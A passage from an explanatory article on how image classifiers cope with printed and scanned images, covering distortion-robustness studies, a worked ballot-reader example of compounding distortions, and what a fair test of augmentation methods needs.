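| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Brightness checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
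| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The average over the six rose from 57 to 88 percent, so the distorted pictures contained much information that the model had not been using. Joren and colleagues found the same with scans of edited photographs. Fine-tuning on the test distortions checks whether the test images contain enough information to be classified, but it is little help in predicting how well the model would handle a distortion it has not seen.

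The best models matched or beat the best of 19 people on most of the distortions. People did better in some cases, such as the strongest vertical lines. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models have become better at handling unexpected images, though they often do so in ways that people do not.

Prints and scans are probably less unusual for a web-trained model than mosaics of other pictures, because the web contains many scanned photographs and documents. Good accuracy on an office's scans might therefore come from training on similar scans. The office would benefit either way, but in that case the accuracy would be weaker evidence that the model can handle a printer or scanner that produces unusual images.

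### From software distortions to real prints

The tests of AugMix, Siedel's combination and LAION-C all used distortions made by software, so they do not show a gain on real prints. Mintun and colleagues did not study real-world distortions either, but they note that two earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about whether robustness to synthetic distortions carries over to real ones. They suggest that both could be right if one study's synthetic distortions were more similar to the real ones than the other's were.

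Results from studies closer to printing are also mixed. Purnekar and colleagues found that training on simulated scans helped detectors handle digital processing they had not seen in training, which is transfer in the opposite direction. In document reading, accuracy was much higher on simulated scans than on real ones.

Printing and scanning also combine several changes, while most of these tests apply one at a time. In the invented ballot reader, a blank bubble has a darkness of 0.15 and the threshold is 0.45. If either ink spread or the scanner's tone curve adds 0.20, the reader still classifies the bubble as blank. If both do, the darkness reaches 0.55 and the reader counts a vote. A classifier that scores well on blur, noise and darkening separately may therefore score badly on a scan that has all three. AugMix combines operations during training, whereas Geirhos and colleagues applied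 only one distortion per image, even when they trained a network on several.

The distance measure could help a developer choose a simulator before labelling any images, because it needs only digital images and scans of their prints. The developer would pass both through a trained network, calculate the average change that printing makes, and check whether any of the simulator's settings come close. A large distance would be a useful warning against the simulator, but a small one would be weaker evidence in its favour, especially for a printer that mainly darkens the image, because the measure worked poorly for brightness.

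### What a fair test needs

A fair test of augmentation for printed and scanned images would use printed and scanned copies of the clean test images. It would compare ordinary training, a broad method such as AugMix, a print-scan simulator and training on real scans, with the same network and the same amount of training for each. Geirhos and colleagues got better results when they trained on two distortions instead of one, but they also doubled the length of training, which may explain most of the improvement.

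The test printers and scanners must not be used for training or for choosing settings. If a developer tries twenty blur widths and keeps the one that works best on the test scanner, the result no longer measures performance on an unfamiliar machine. Mintun and colleagues make the same point about distortions in general. They count each kind of distortion as one example and recommend separate sets of distortions for training, choosing settings and final testing. By that count, ImageNet-C has only 15 examples, despite its very large number of images.

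Ten thousand ballot bubbles from one printer and scanner test a classifier on only one set of equipment, so a test needs several devices, with a separate score for each. An average accuracy of 95 percent across five printers could mean 95 percent on every printer, or 99 percent on four and 79 percent on the fifth.

Accuracy on clean images should be reported with these scores, because a method can improve accuracy on scans while lowering it on the original digital files. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with VGG-16, training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on noisy images by 22.4 points and lowered it on clean ones by 22.9. If a fifth of an office's images were noisy and the rest clean, this training would lower overall accuracy from about 79 to 65 percent.
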